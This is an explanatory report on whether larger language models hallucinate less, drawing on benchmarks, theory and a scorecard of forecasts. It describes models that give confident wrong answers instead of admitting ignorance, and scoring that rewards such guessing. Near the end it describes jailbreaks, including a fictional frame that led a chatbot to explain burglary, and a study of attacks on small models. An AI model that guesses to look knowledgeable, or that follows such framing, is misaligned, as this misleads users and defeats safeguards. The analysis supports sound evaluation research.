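In 2022, Google reported results for LaMDA, a family of dialogue models with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters. Human raters judged, among other things, how often authoritative sources supported the models' factual claims. Increasing size alone improved the quality of conversation, but it improved factual support less. Google got larger gains by training the models further on examples that raters had labelled and by letting them use outside sources such as a search system.

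In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its new reasoning model, o3, hallucinated about twice as often as the older o1 on PersonQA, a test that asks about public figures. o3 gave more right answers than o1 (59% against 47%) but also more hallucinated ones (33% against 16%), which OpenAI attributed to o3 making more claims overall. If both percentages are shares of all the questions, o3 answered 92% of them and o1 answered 63%, so for every hundred questions o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones.

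This comparison was between product generations, and OpenAI emphasized o3's extra reinforcement learning, not extra parameters. The same report also offered some evidence that size helps. The smaller o4-mini did worst of the three models, with 36% accuracy and a 48% hallucination rate, which OpenAI attributed to small models having less knowledge of the world.

### A benchmark that lets models decline

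If a test counts only right answers, a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong guesses. The paper comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes rankings.

The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed any that were ambiguous or too easy. Each question has one short, exact answer, such as the energy content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

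The models answer from memory, without a search tool. They are instructed to be clear if they do not know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer", so guessing goes against these instructions. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in the original version, then grades each answer. For coal coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

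Let $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. Jackson and colleagues report three figures:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

Accuracy measures how much the model knows. The hallucination rate covers only the questions the model fails to get right. A model with a rate of 90% gives a wrong answer to nine in ten of those questions instead of declining to answer. The index adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and runs from −100 to 100.

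Only three of the 36 models in the paper scored above zero on the index, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8, so a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth with a score of zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. The most cautious model still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

### Turning the rate into wrong answers

A hallucination rate of 80% does not mean that 80% of a model's answers are wrong, because the rate leaves out all the questions it got right. To find the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, multiply the share it did not get right by the hallucination rate:

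$$\text{Wrong share} = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \text{hallucination rate}$$

GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. That rate applies to the 61% of questions it didn't get right, so it hallucinated on about 49% of all questions. The table gives the same calculation for three other models, using figures from the paper and from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

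| Model, November 2025 | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller, cheaper models, gave less than half as many correct answers as GPT-5, but also less than half as many wrong ones. Grok 4 and GPT-5 gave equally many correct answers, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per hundred questions. A ranking by accuracy would put Haiku last and the other three models almost level.

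These are error rates on hard questions. The question writers tried to ask about facts that only an expert would know, and they used leading models' results to keep the test difficult. GPT-5 was not wrong on half of what ordinary users asked it in 2025. The comparison between models is more informative than any single figure, though a test that GPT-5 wrote may slightly favor GPT-5.

### What size predicted

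Jackson and colleagues plotted results against parameter count for the open-weight models, whose size is known because their developers publish the trained network. Larger models were clearly more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Size alone was not enough to predict a model's place on the index. Two fairly small Nvidia models, with 9 billion and 49 billion parameters, scored higher on the index than models of similar or greater size.

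According to Artificial Analysis, Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from Meta, also beat larger versions of Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, because its hallucination rate was only 51%. Grok 4 was the most accurate model at launch. Artificial Analysis suggested that its size might be the reason, since Elon Musk had recently said it had 3 trillion parameters. But Grok 4 gave about as many wrong answers as right ones.

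General ability was no better a predictor, which counts against both the next-generation claim and the same-recipe one. Artificial Analysis also runs an "Intelligence Index" that combines tests of coding, science, reasoning and other skills. Some models that did well on it, such as MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b, had high hallucination rates and did badly on AA-Omniscience, whereas Llama 3.1 405B did the reverse.

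The open-weight models come from different companies that used different data and post-training, so the plots can't isolate the effect of size. If large models came disproportionately from companies that train their models to answer everything, the plots could hide a real benefit of size. The result shows that size doesn't reliably predict whether a model will admit ignorance, though it may still be one influence among several.

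By September 2026, the model with the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard was MiniCPM5-1B, at 1%. Its name indicates that it has about a billion parameters. The share of all questions a model answers wrongly can't exceed its hallucination rate, so MiniCPM5-1B was wrong on at most 1% of them. A model that small presumably knew very few of the answers and declined nearly every question, so its low rate is no reason to prefer it and shows that a model can achieve a low hallucination rate with little knowledge.

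### The position in late 2026

Artificial Analysis replaced the original test with version 1.1 in October 2026. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, added new ones, corrected others and changed the grading model. Most models score lower on version 1.1 because the questions changed, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

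At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Claude's net score (the new name for the index) was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. That is about 69% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, which is its hallucination rate.

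Where Artificial Analysis reports the net score and the hallucination rate but not the accuracy, the definitions allow one to work it out. Write $S$ for the net score divided by 100, $A$ for accuracy and $H$ for the hallucination rate. The net score is the right share minus the wrong share, so $S = A - H(1-A)$, and therefore

$$A = \frac{S + H}{1 + H}$$

Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, with $S = 0.54$ and $H = 0.11$, which gives an accuracy of about 59% and wrong answers on about 5% of questions. Gemini 4 Argon's net score was not among the top three, the lowest of which was 46, so its accuracy can't have been much above 48%. It would be wrong on about 2% of questions at that accuracy, and on no more than 4% at any lower accuracy.

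At the other extreme, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, had a hallucination rate of 94% and an index score of −10 when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it on the original version of the benchmark in April 2026. These scores imply that it answered about 43% of questions correctly and about 53% incorrectly.

| Model | Test version | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
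|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1 | At most about 48% | 4% | 2–4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | About 59% | 11% | About 5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | About 69% | About 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Original | About 43% | 94% | About 53% |

The change of version is too small to explain the wide gap between Argon and V4 Pro. The two models may have answered a similar number of questions correctly, but V4 Pro gave more than ten times as many wrong answers. Fable 5.1 answered far more questions correctly than either, yet it gave wrong answers at least five times as often as Argon.

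Artificial Analysis lists Fable 5.1 as running with a "default fallback", which apparently means that another model can answer when Fable does not. Its entry for the earlier Fable 5 names Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Some of the right and wrong answers counted in Fable 5.1's score may therefore have come from another model.

### Same size, fewer wrong answers

Developers have cut hallucination rates without making their models more accurate. In July 2026 DeepSeek updated V4 Flash, the smaller counterpart to V4 Pro. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the update left the size at 284 billion parameters and the accuracy at 37%, but lowered the hallucination rate by 11 points to 84%. By the formula above, wrong answers fell from about 60% of all questions to 53%. Because neither size nor accuracy changed, something in the training or the product must have made the model decline to answer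 more often.

Google made a much larger change between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro was far more accurate than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* put its hallucination rate at 88%, the same as before. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the rate fell by 38 points with 3.1 Pro. Accuracy hardly changed, and in March 2026 Artificial Analysis listed it as 56% for the old model and 55% for the new one. The share of questions answered wrongly therefore fell from about 39% to about 23% without a gain in knowledge.

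OpenAI's improvement in September 2026 is harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at their maximum reasoning setting, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. If Astra answered 60% of the questions correctly, for example, Sol answered 56% correctly, and wrong answers fell from about 40% to 20% of the total. Wrong answers also fall by about half at other plausible accuracies. Both scores come from the original version of the test, so the switch to version 1.1 doesn't explain the drop.

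But Astra also cost 2.5 times as much per token (a fragment of text, the unit developers charge by), and it may well be a larger model. Its size could have contributed to the extra 4 points of accuracy. Size is a less convincing explanation for the fall in the hallucination rate, because many large models still have rates around 90%.

### Larger and smaller models from the same family

Comparing models within a family controls for some of the differences between companies. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and tested several families on it. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of these models, but their names and prices leave little doubt about which are larger. The table shows two pairs of models from that paper alongside DeepSeek's V4 models, which Artificial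 Analysis tested on the original AA-Omniscience.

| Smaller model → larger model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate, as AA-Omniscience defines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku → Claude 3 Opus | 5% → 24% | 20% → 37% | 21% → 48% |
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-4o | 9% → 38% | 91% → 61% | 99% → 98% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash → V4 Pro | 37% → 43% | 60% → 53% | 96% → 94% |

The larger model answered more questions correctly in all three pairs. In the OpenAI and DeepSeek pairs it also gave fewer wrong answers, but only because it had learned more facts. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o both answered almost every question, so each additional fact GPT-4o had learned replaced a wrong answer with a right one. V4 Pro gave fewer wrong answers than V4 Flash for nearly the same reason.

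The Anthropic models behaved differently. Claude 3 Haiku declined 75% of the questions, while Claude 3 Opus declined 40%. Opus gave many more right answers, but also nearly twice as many wrong ones. Anthropic may have trained Haiku to decline more readily. Or the same training may have led the more capable model to attempt more questions, including some just beyond its ability. The published results don't show which explanation is correct.

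Developers may also have distilled the small models from larger ones, so even these pairs may differ in more than size. They therefore give no firm estimate of how much a tenfold increase in parameters would reduce hallucination.

The strongest evidence that scale alone reduces wrong answers comes from GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. OpenAI described it as its largest model and promoted it mainly as a product of bigger pre-training, without the long step-by-step reasoning of o1. On SimpleQA it answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, against 38% for GPT-4o, and 37% incorrectly, down from about 61%. This is a large improvement, and it supports those who expected scale to help. But the right and wrong answers still added up to almost 100%, so GPT-4.5 almost never declined to answer, and a model that always answers will keep making errors unless it knows the answer to every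 question it is asked.

### Long answers and conversations

Larger models do better on at least one demanding test of longer answers, *HalluHard* (2026). It starts 950 conversations with a model, each from a question about legal cases, research, medical guidelines or coding. The model has to cite a source for its factual claims. An automated judge then searches the web, opens the sources, including PDFs, and checks whether they support what the model attributed to them.

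Larger models hallucinated less in these tests, but the problem remained serious. Even the best combination tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%. This rate measures unsupported claims, so it can't be compared with the rates on AA-Omniscience. A model with search can find a real paper and still misreport its contents, and this error was harder to reduce than inventing a paper. Reasoning and the type of knowledge also affected how much models hallucinated.

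*HalluHard* tests several abilities that AA-Omniscience does not. A model needs to choose useful searches, understand a long document and keep track of what the user said three turns earlier. These skills usually improve as models become more capable. When a model misreads a court judgment it has been given, it has failed at reading rather than at admitting ignorance, and a more capable model should misread less often.

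Length brings a problem of its own, because an answer that contains many claims has many chances to go wrong. If each claim has probability $e$ of being false, and the errors are independent, an answer with $n$ claims contains at least one error with probability

$$1 - (1-e)^n$$

If 1% of a model's claims are false, an answer with 100 claims has a 63% chance of containing at least one false claim. Halving the error rate to 0.5% lowers this to 39%. But if the better model also writes answers that are twice as long, the chance goes back up to 63%. A study would then report that hallucination had halved if it counted errors per claim, but that nothing had changed if it counted answers with errors.

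Errors in a real conversation are not independent, either. *HalluHard* observes that early mistakes carry forward into later turns. A model that invents a court case in its first reply may then describe the judge's reasoning and recommend a legal strategy based on it. Scale can help if it makes the first mistake less likely or helps the model notice it afterwards, but not much if the model treats its own earlier text as established fact.

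The kind of question also matters. A coding model can work out that some requests are impossible, such as sorting a list without reading any of its entries, and a better reasoner is more likely to do so. But if a user asks for the name of a function in an obscure software library, several names may look equally plausible, and reasoning won't reveal which one exists. A benchmark full of impossible requests will therefore tend to favour more capable models, while scores on one full of obscure names will depend much more on how readily a model abstains.

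### Verdicts on the predictions

The same-recipe claim is half right about hallucination. Adding parameters and data gives a model more knowledge, which means fewer wrong answers from models that answer everything. But it doesn't reliably make a model decline when it doesn't know the answer. The eventual-fix claim has done much better, since Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon were wrong on no more than about one hard question in twenty. But those results came in late 2026, after most of the deadlines had passed.

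| Forecaster | Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Branwen, 2020 | Problems "vanish" in very large networks | Too vague to score |
| Sutskever, 2023 | "Quite a high chance" that feedback would address hallucination "completely", loosely within two years | Missed |
| Schulman, 2023 | Reinforcement learning can reduce guessing | Held in part |
| Altman, 2023 | "A much, much better place" by mid-2025 at the latest | Missed |
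| Suleyman, 2023 | "Largely eliminated by 2025" | Missed as posted; too vague with the 20% allowance |
| Gates, 2023 | Models can learn "over time" to tell fact from fiction | Too vague to score |
| Crovitz, for 2024 | Models "begin to stop" making things up | Too vague to score |
| Habib, 2024 | Solvable "within a year" | Missed |
| Nielsen, 2025 | "An insignificant issue" in most domains by 2027 | Not yet due |
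| Huang, Hong Kong | Largely trustworthy answers in "several years" | Not yet due |
| Huang, February 2026 | "No longer hallucinating" | Missed |

Of the predictions that failed, Altman's came closest to being right. GPT-4.5 came out within the period he gave and produced far fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o, so someone could argue that OpenAI had reached "a much, much better place". But he also said that people would no longer be talking about the problem, which is a stricter standard. In April 2025, two months before his latest possible deadline, OpenAI reported that its new flagship reasoning model hallucinated twice as often as the previous one. The Metaculus question on a fivefold improvement, which closed that June, also resolved No.

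Sutskever stated a probability, which a single miss cannot disprove, but the timing and the word "completely" still count against him. Schulman's forecast, which promised less and set no date, was more accurate. The updates to DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro reduced bad guesses without increasing knowledge, as he would have expected from training that rewards expressing doubt when it is warranted. The published results do not establish that reinforcement learning was the cause, so his forecast held only in part.

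The deadline for Habib's forecast passed in April 2025, the month o3 came out. His diagnosis, that post-training was damaging the models' calibration, has held up better than his timing. It fits a problem that developers could reduce by changing how they train models, without changing the models' size. He underestimated how long developers would take to make that change, and some still had not made it in 2026.

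Suleyman predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated". By the end of 2025 the leading models were still far from that on AA-Omniscience, where they got between a fifth and a half of the questions wrong. If his prediction allowed for 20% errors, as Marcus said it did, then whether it came true depends on which questions are used, and Suleyman didn't specify them.

Huang's February 2026 statement was false of several leading models from the same months, even on The Decoder's more charitable reading. Google had just cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate by 38 points, but the model still gave a wrong answer about half the time when it failed to find the right one. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released two months later, had a rate of 94%.

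Nielsen's forecast runs until 2027 and could still prove right for document summaries, the task behind his data. His reasoning looks weaker than the forecast, because he assumed that a model that knows more will also hallucinate less. In late 2026, the most knowledgeable model on AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1, gave at least five times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Argon.

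## Why does a model that knows more still guess?

A model can learn many facts without learning to hold back when it lacks one, because most training and testing rewards only knowing the facts. In a September 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues explained this in two stages. During pre-training, a model that imitates text well will produce some falsehoods even if all the text is true. Afterwards, developers judge models mainly by tests on which a guess can raise the score but never lower it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is a revised version, published in *Nature* with new experiments. Three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, which might well prefer to blame tests the whole industry shares, but anyone can check the mathematics.

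### Why imitation produces falsehoods

A base model doesn't label statements as true or false. It does give every possible statement some probability of being its next output, and Kalai and colleagues use those probabilities as a makeshift truth test. A statement passes as valid if its probability is above a cutoff, and otherwise fails. They imagine giving this test a mixture in which half the statements are true ones from the source of the training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. The share that the test sorts wrongly limits how truthful the model can be:

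$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of statements that the test sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements the model could plausibly make, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The cutoff is $1/|E|$.

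The factor of two comes from how the test is built. The falsehoods share half the mixture equally, so each makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of it. If one of them passes as valid, the model must give it a probability above the cutoff of $1/|E|$, and so produces it more than twice as often as it appears in the mixture. The test can also reject a true statement because the model gives it too little probability to pass the cutoff. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability on statements below the cutoff as the real text does. Only a little of that can be on true statements, because there are few of them and each has a low probability, so the rest is on falsehoods.

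If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the model has no grounds for preferring one date, so the test does no better than chance and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is one half. There are 364 wrong dates for the one right date, so $|V|/|E|$ is very small. The bound then implies that more than 99% of the dates a calibrated model gives for that person will be wrong.

Pre-training keeps $\delta$ small. If a model gave too little total probability to the statements above the cutoff, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would lower its loss, so training would tend to make that change. A small $\delta$ means the model is calibrated to the text, which is a weaker condition than the match between confidence and accuracy that Habib had in mind.

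### The floor set by facts seen once

Suppose a small training text mentions birthdays ten times: a singer's four times, a footballer's three times, and three other people's once each. If one mention is removed at random, there is a 30% chance that the remaining text doesn't include that person's birthday. So if people ask about each birthday as often as the text mentions it, the next one they ask about should be new to the model about 30% of the time. The base model will usually give a date anyway, because its training text does, and the date will almost always be wrong.

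This way of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing. Kalai and colleagues use it to prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate (the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once), $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, and $N$ is the number of training examples. With ten mentions the third term is about 15, so the theorem guarantees nothing and the example conveys only the idea. With 100 million mentions that term shrinks to about 1.5 percentage points. If 20% of those mentions were singletons, a calibrated base model would get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm that comes close to this floor, so the estimate isn't needlessly gloomy.

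The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact is written in only one way, and that users' questions resemble those in training. Real text has mistakes and many wordings, which should push the error rate up. The theorem also assumes that the answers follow no pattern. This holds for birthdays, but a model can often work out a person's likely nationality from other things it has read, so the theorem's minimum error rate needn't apply there.

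The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, and the floor holds for any learning algorithm. More data helps when it repeats facts; models rarely get capital cities wrong, because every capital appears many times. But new text also introduces new people. If ten further mentions repeated the three rare birthdays and added three new people, the singleton rate would fall from 30% to 15%, but the model would have three new facts it had seen only once.

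Other errors occur because a model is too crude for its task, and the case for scale is much stronger here. Language models of the 1980s often chose each word by looking at only the previous two. Such a model can't tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" came too early in the sentence, so it gets at least half of these cases wrong. A longer context solves the problem. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", whereas the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 could spell out the word and count correctly.

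Invented references probably belong with these errors. Authors list their publications on web pages and CVs, so most titles appear more than once, yet chatbots have often made up titles. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases. A larger network may store them better, which would fit the fall in invented references from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 that Nielsen cited.

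### Why guessing pays on most tests

Post-training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" about the birthdays it has never seen, but most tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. A model with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average if it answers and none if it abstains, so guessing raises its expected score whenever $p$ is above zero. On 3,650 questions about unknown birthdays, a model that guesses will make about 3,640 false statements but still score about ten points more than a model that abstains.

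Extra knowledge raises $p$ on the questions it covers. On the rest, a wrong guess still scores no worse than not answering, so this rule doesn't reward a model that knows more for guessing less.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, a test of software repair, a model scores zero whether it submits a broken patch or admits it doesn't have a fix. The exception, WildBench, uses another model to grade responses from 1 to 10. Under its grading instructions, an admission of ignorance could score 3 or 4, since it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer with some hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

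A benchmark's scoring can encourage guessing even if developers don't train on the benchmark. They use scores to choose data, methods and which version to release, and each choice can favour the version that guesses. The reward models used in post-training may also encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that they favour confident, fluent answers, which is close to what Schulman described in 2023.

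### Two small models on SimpleQA

In OpenAI's post about the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues compared o4-mini with a newer small model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, on SimpleQA's short factual questions. They tested o4-mini and GPT-5-mini again for the *Nature* version, first with the questions alone and then with an added instruction to make a best guess because only right answers earn credit.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
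|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 figures | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| *Nature*, plain questions | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| *Nature*, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

A leaderboard based on accuracy in the 2025 figures would put o4-mini two points ahead of GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The later runs show that its lead came from guessing. When GPT-5-mini was told to guess, it overtook o4-mini on accuracy and became almost as unreliable.

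The extra guesses also show that GPT-5-mini had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong. The instruction led it to answer about 62 more questions in every hundred, which added about 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones. Only about one in eleven of these extra guesses was right, compared with 43% of its answers to the plain questions.

### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose putting an instruction in the question itself. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects

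$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

points from answering. This is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$.

At $t = 0.75$ a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.) If a model is 60% confident, a guess has an expected score of 0.6 points under the usual rule. Under the new rule the expected score is $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, so the model does better to abstain. At 80% confidence the expected score under the new rule is 0.2, so it should answer.

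Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that the American SAT once used. Kalai and colleagues want to state the penalty openly and build it into the main benchmarks, since developers can ignore a separate hallucination test. The penalty should be stated because the right amount of caution depends on the stakes. If a test hides its penalty, a model tuned for a harsh penalty will score lower than a bolder one when the penalty is mild, and higher when it is harsh. A model given the penalty could do well in both cases.

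To see how scoring affects a developer's choices, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple method on four leading models. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged that its answers disagreed. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 when one point was deducted for each wrong answer. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 also had lower accuracy and higher penalised scores. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method, even though it made all four models more reliable.

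When the questions stated the scoring rule, the remedy helped at every penalty tested, including zero. The result at zero is weak evidence about abstention, because with no penalty the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to decline every question. Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer doesn't make it cautious enough if its training hasn't taught it to use that information.

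Some laboratories have begun to change what they report. By 2026 Anthropic was using a net score, like the one on AA-Omniscience, in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify by how much. Google, however, reported plain accuracy on SimpleQA in its launch post for Gemini 3, even though OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* had set the goal of as many right answers as possible with as few wrong ones.

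### Is hallucination mathematically inevitable?

Hallucination can still be avoided under both of the theorems that seem to make it mathematically necessary. If it were unavoidable, changing the scoring would do little good.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the singleton result. The proof applies only to calibrated models, and they concluded that post-training might be needed to reduce this kind of error. A system that looks up a fixed set of answers, does sums on a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else will never hallucinate. The theorem doesn't cover this system because it says "I don't know" far more often than people do in ordinary text, so it isn't calibrated. It would be a poor chatbot, so the practical question is how much usefulness a developer has to give up to reduce hallucination.

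Xu and co-authors proved the more sweeping theorem in 2024. Suzuki, He and colleagues restate it in a slightly stronger form in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025): for some possible set of right answers, every language model gives unacceptable output on infinitely many questions. The proof is a diagonal argument. Every model is a computer program, and one can number all possible programs, assign each a separate infinite set of questions, and define the right answer to each question as something other than what the assigned program outputs. Every program is then wrong on infinitely many questions, regardless of its size or training.

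Suzuki and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it matters in practice, because an infinite set of questions can still be very unlikely to come up. Suppose users ask the first question on an infinite list half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and so on, halving at each step. Infinitely many questions come after the twentieth, but together they make up less than one in a million of the questions users ask. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough correct training examples, the probability of hallucination can be made as close to zero as desired, even though the set of failures remains infinite.

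Their proof needs a huge amount of data because it uses a program that memorises questions and answers. For questions of up to 20 characters in an alphabet of 27, their formula requires more than $10^{30}$ examples. They also show that no method can do much better in the worst case without some assumption about how language works. Their result defeats the claim that the 2024 theorem explains real hallucinations, but it doesn't show that anyone could collect enough data to eliminate them.

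The 2024 theorem also depends on its definition of hallucination, which covers any output outside the acceptable set, including "I don't know". If "I don't know" were always acceptable, a program that gave only that answer would never hallucinate, and the diagonal argument would fail. Abstention is therefore the better reply in practice, because learning to abstain takes far less data than learning the answer to every question.

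A model may not need to be large to say when it can't answer, either. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can say so, while a model that knows some has to work out whether it knows enough to answer. This fits the previous section's mixed results on model size.

Some critics think the cause is more fundamental than scoring or calibration. InfoQ (2025) quotes Rebecca Parsons, of the consultancy ThoughtWorks, as saying that hallucinations are all a language model produces and that "we find some of them useful". It also reports Gary Marcus's view that models can't check their own facts because they have no grasp of reality. Parsons is right that the same process produces true and false answers. But Marcus's claim is hard to reconcile with GPT-5-mini's results. The model was right far more often on the questions it answered when it was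 allowed to abstain than on those it answered only when told to guess, so it must have had some usable signal of which answers were likely to be wrong.

### Training a model to abstain

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes a method called R-Tuning, in which developers first record which questions a model gets right. They then train it to give the correct answer to every question, followed by "I am sure" if it had been right and "I am unsure" if it hadn't. The "unsure" examples teach the model to give answers it didn't know, which Schulman thought could encourage it to make things up, though the label is supposed to prevent that.

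TruthRL uses reinforcement learning instead, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and, in the basic version, 0 for abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this fixes the threshold at 50%, however hard the questions are. Developers can move the threshold by changing the reward for abstention. If that reward is $r$, answering has the higher expected reward when $p$ is above $(1+r)/2$. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* also tests abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 25% and 75%.

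A sound scoring rule can still produce bad training. In the usual method, the model gives several responses to the same question, and the algorithm strengthens those that score above the group's average. If the model has a 5% chance of getting a question right, the chance that eight attempts are all wrong is about two-thirds. Any abstentions in the group then score best, so the algorithm strengthens them, and the model may stop trying before it finds the right answer. Once all eight responses are "I don't know", their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them. *KARL* (2026) calls this an "abstention trap" and reports that it can keep accuracy from improving or even lower it.

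*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this kind of collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to the scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend, because training may not reach the behaviour that earns the most points. The paper acknowledges that other researchers have reported successes with the three-way reward. A more knowledgeable model should also collapse this way less often. If it has a 40% chance of being right, eight attempts would all be wrong less than 2% of the time. Scale may therefore make abstention easier to teach, but the model still has to be trained to abstain.

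Another objection is that the incentive account gives too much weight to evaluations. OpenAI itself acknowledges in its post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", and the experiment with the four models shows why a developer might reject a remedy, but not that any has. Developers can evidently resist the pressure, since the same leaderboards were in place when Anthropic released Claude 3 Haiku, which declined three-quarters of the questions on SimpleQA.

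A model may lose little accuracy by guessing less. Google sharply reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong answers while its accuracy on AA-Omniscience fell by only one point, about what we would expect if a model gives up guesses that are seldom right. But when two rivals are a point apart on a leaderboard, a drop of that size is enough to change which one ranks first.

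## Have larger models become harder to jailbreak?

The best-defended AI products have become much harder to jailbreak since 2024, mainly because developers have put more work into defending them, but no defence now in use stops every attack. Model size matters less, and it can make jailbreaking either harder or easier. A larger model may refuse plainly worded requests for harmful help more often and still be easier to fool with an elaborate one.

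### Ability helps both sides

A more capable model should be better at noticing that the crime-novel scene in the earlier example teaches burglary. But the chatbot also needed ability to write that scene, because it had to accept the fictional frame, keep to it and describe a method that would work. A model that loses track of complicated requests is hard to trick this way.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, measured both effects in 59 small open-weight models, the largest with about 5 billion parameters. They asked each model 70 harmful questions directly, then again using eleven published attacks. A separate classifier judged whether the replies were harmful. The table shows how often models from four families complied. StableLM's 12-billion-parameter model was one of two larger models they added for comparison.

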